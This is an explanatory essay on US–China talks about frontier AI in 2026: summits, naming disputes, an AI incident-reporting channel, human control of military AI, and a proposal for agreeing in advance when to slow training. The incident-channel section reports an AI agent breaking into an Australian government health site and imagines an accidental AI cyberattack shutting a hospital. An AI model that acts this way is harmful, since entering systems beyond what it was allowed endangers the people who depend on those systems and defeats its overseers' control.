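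The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss slowing frontier AI development. At their summit in Washington in late September, Trump and Xi agreed instead to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a session due in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to work on a memorandum about crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

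The two governments' accounts of the talks used different names for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term. The White House called the talks the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, while Chinese accounts refer to an AI dialogue. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could discuss the matter further, which stops short of adopting the term.

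The disagreement about the name had little to do with AGI, since Washington uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But it could cause trouble if the governments ever wrote a restraint agreement, because under Washington's definition a ban on developing superintelligence would cover nearly all software that makes predictions, while under the researchers' definition it would cover almost nothing that exists.

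Trump ruled out a slowdown as Xi was leaving, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said that China wanted to stop American progress because America was ahead by a year or more, and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". He needn't believe in AGI to think this, because anyone who values a lead in AI for ordinary commercial or military reasons has something to lose from a common limit.

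If neither government thinks AGI is near and decisive, the hopeful argument doesn't apply, because both are doubters. Each might then lose 5 from a limit and gain 3, like the doubter in the example, and neither would have reason to offer the other anything in return for signing.

### What an incident channel can do

Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood the incident channel was already running, but the White House had given no starting date. On 10 November Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). InfoCom, a Greek technology site, noted that the governments hadn't said which incidents would justify using the channel or what they would have to disclose.

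A government might use the channel to warn the other country that an AI agent had broken into its computers. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of Brookings gives the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Without a warning, the victim might think the attack was deliberate and retaliate. This benefit doesn't depend on AGI, and it would be greatest between governments with little trust in each other.

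But a government can only report incidents it knows about. Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need to make their AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. In June, for example, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health site. OpenAI noticed in August and told Australia on 10 September, so a hotline between governments would have been useless for most of that time.

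Communication may help restraint later, by letting technical staff get to know each other and by giving both sides a shared record of what goes wrong. But it can also substitute for restraint. The Moscow–Washington hotline opened in 1963, but the superpowers didn't agree to limit their missiles until 1972. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September results may be close to the most the present relationship allows. He argues that China is close enough behind the United States to think it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

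### Shenzhen

Bessent had said the dialogue would let the two sides exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced its rule on remote access to chips. Bessent told CNBC the two leaders wanted people to take part in every military decision an AI makes, and didn't want AI to carry out major military actions on its own. China's state news agency reported that Xi told Trump they should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Both accounts are in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

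If Bessent's account is accurate, the leaders extended the Lima principle from nuclear weapons to major military actions in general. The Chinese line that Rediff quotes is much vaguer and doesn't mention military decisions, so it doesn't confirm that Xi made this promise. "Major" is undefined, and neither account describes a way to check compliance or reports whether officials held the November session of the dialogue. On the same day, Trump told the APEC summit that he opposed international limits on AI, and Bessent said Washington would restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

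| Meeting | What the sides agreed | Limit on building frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing beyond an exchange of views | No |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | No, it covers one use |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To start an official dialogue | No |
| Washington, September 2026 | A November session and an incident channel | No |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions, according to Bessent | No, it covers military use |

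Neither government is known to have proposed a limit on frontier AI to the other at any of these meetings, so we can't tell from the record whether Beijing would have accepted one for little in return.

### Agreeing in advance when to stop

The Chinese proposal closest to restraint came from Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. At the end of September, Liu called for a common language about AI risk, in which the two countries would agree on how much autonomy in an AI is dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when growing risk should lead developers to slow or stop training. This account comes from Newspim, a Korean news agency, which summarised a report in the *South China Morning Post*.

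He thought they could do this without sharing their core technology or ending their competition. He preferred a system that adjusted to changing risks over fixed red lines, and he wanted American companies to take the lead in disclosing information because many of their best models are closed. The proposal is not an official offer, and it does not set a level of risk at which anyone would have to stop.

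A rule about when to stop might still suit governments that disagree about AGI better than an immediate limit would. Suppose they agree to halt larger training runs if an AI can do most AI research without human help. A government that sees a 5 per cent chance of this within five years, and would lose 40 units from a halt, expects to lose only 2 on average by making the promise. A government that sees a 60 per cent chance regards its rival's promise as a serious commitment, because it will probably take effect. If that forecast turns out to be wrong, the government that made it doesn't have to stop its own training runs either.

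The agreement would become hard to keep once an AI passed the test. The doubter would then have strong evidence that AGI was near, so keeping its promise would mean giving up far more than it had expected. The leader would be close to what it regarded as a decisive advantage, and might be the only one that knew its AI had passed. Before that happened, both governments would need to have inspectors in the labs and to have agreed on who would run the test.
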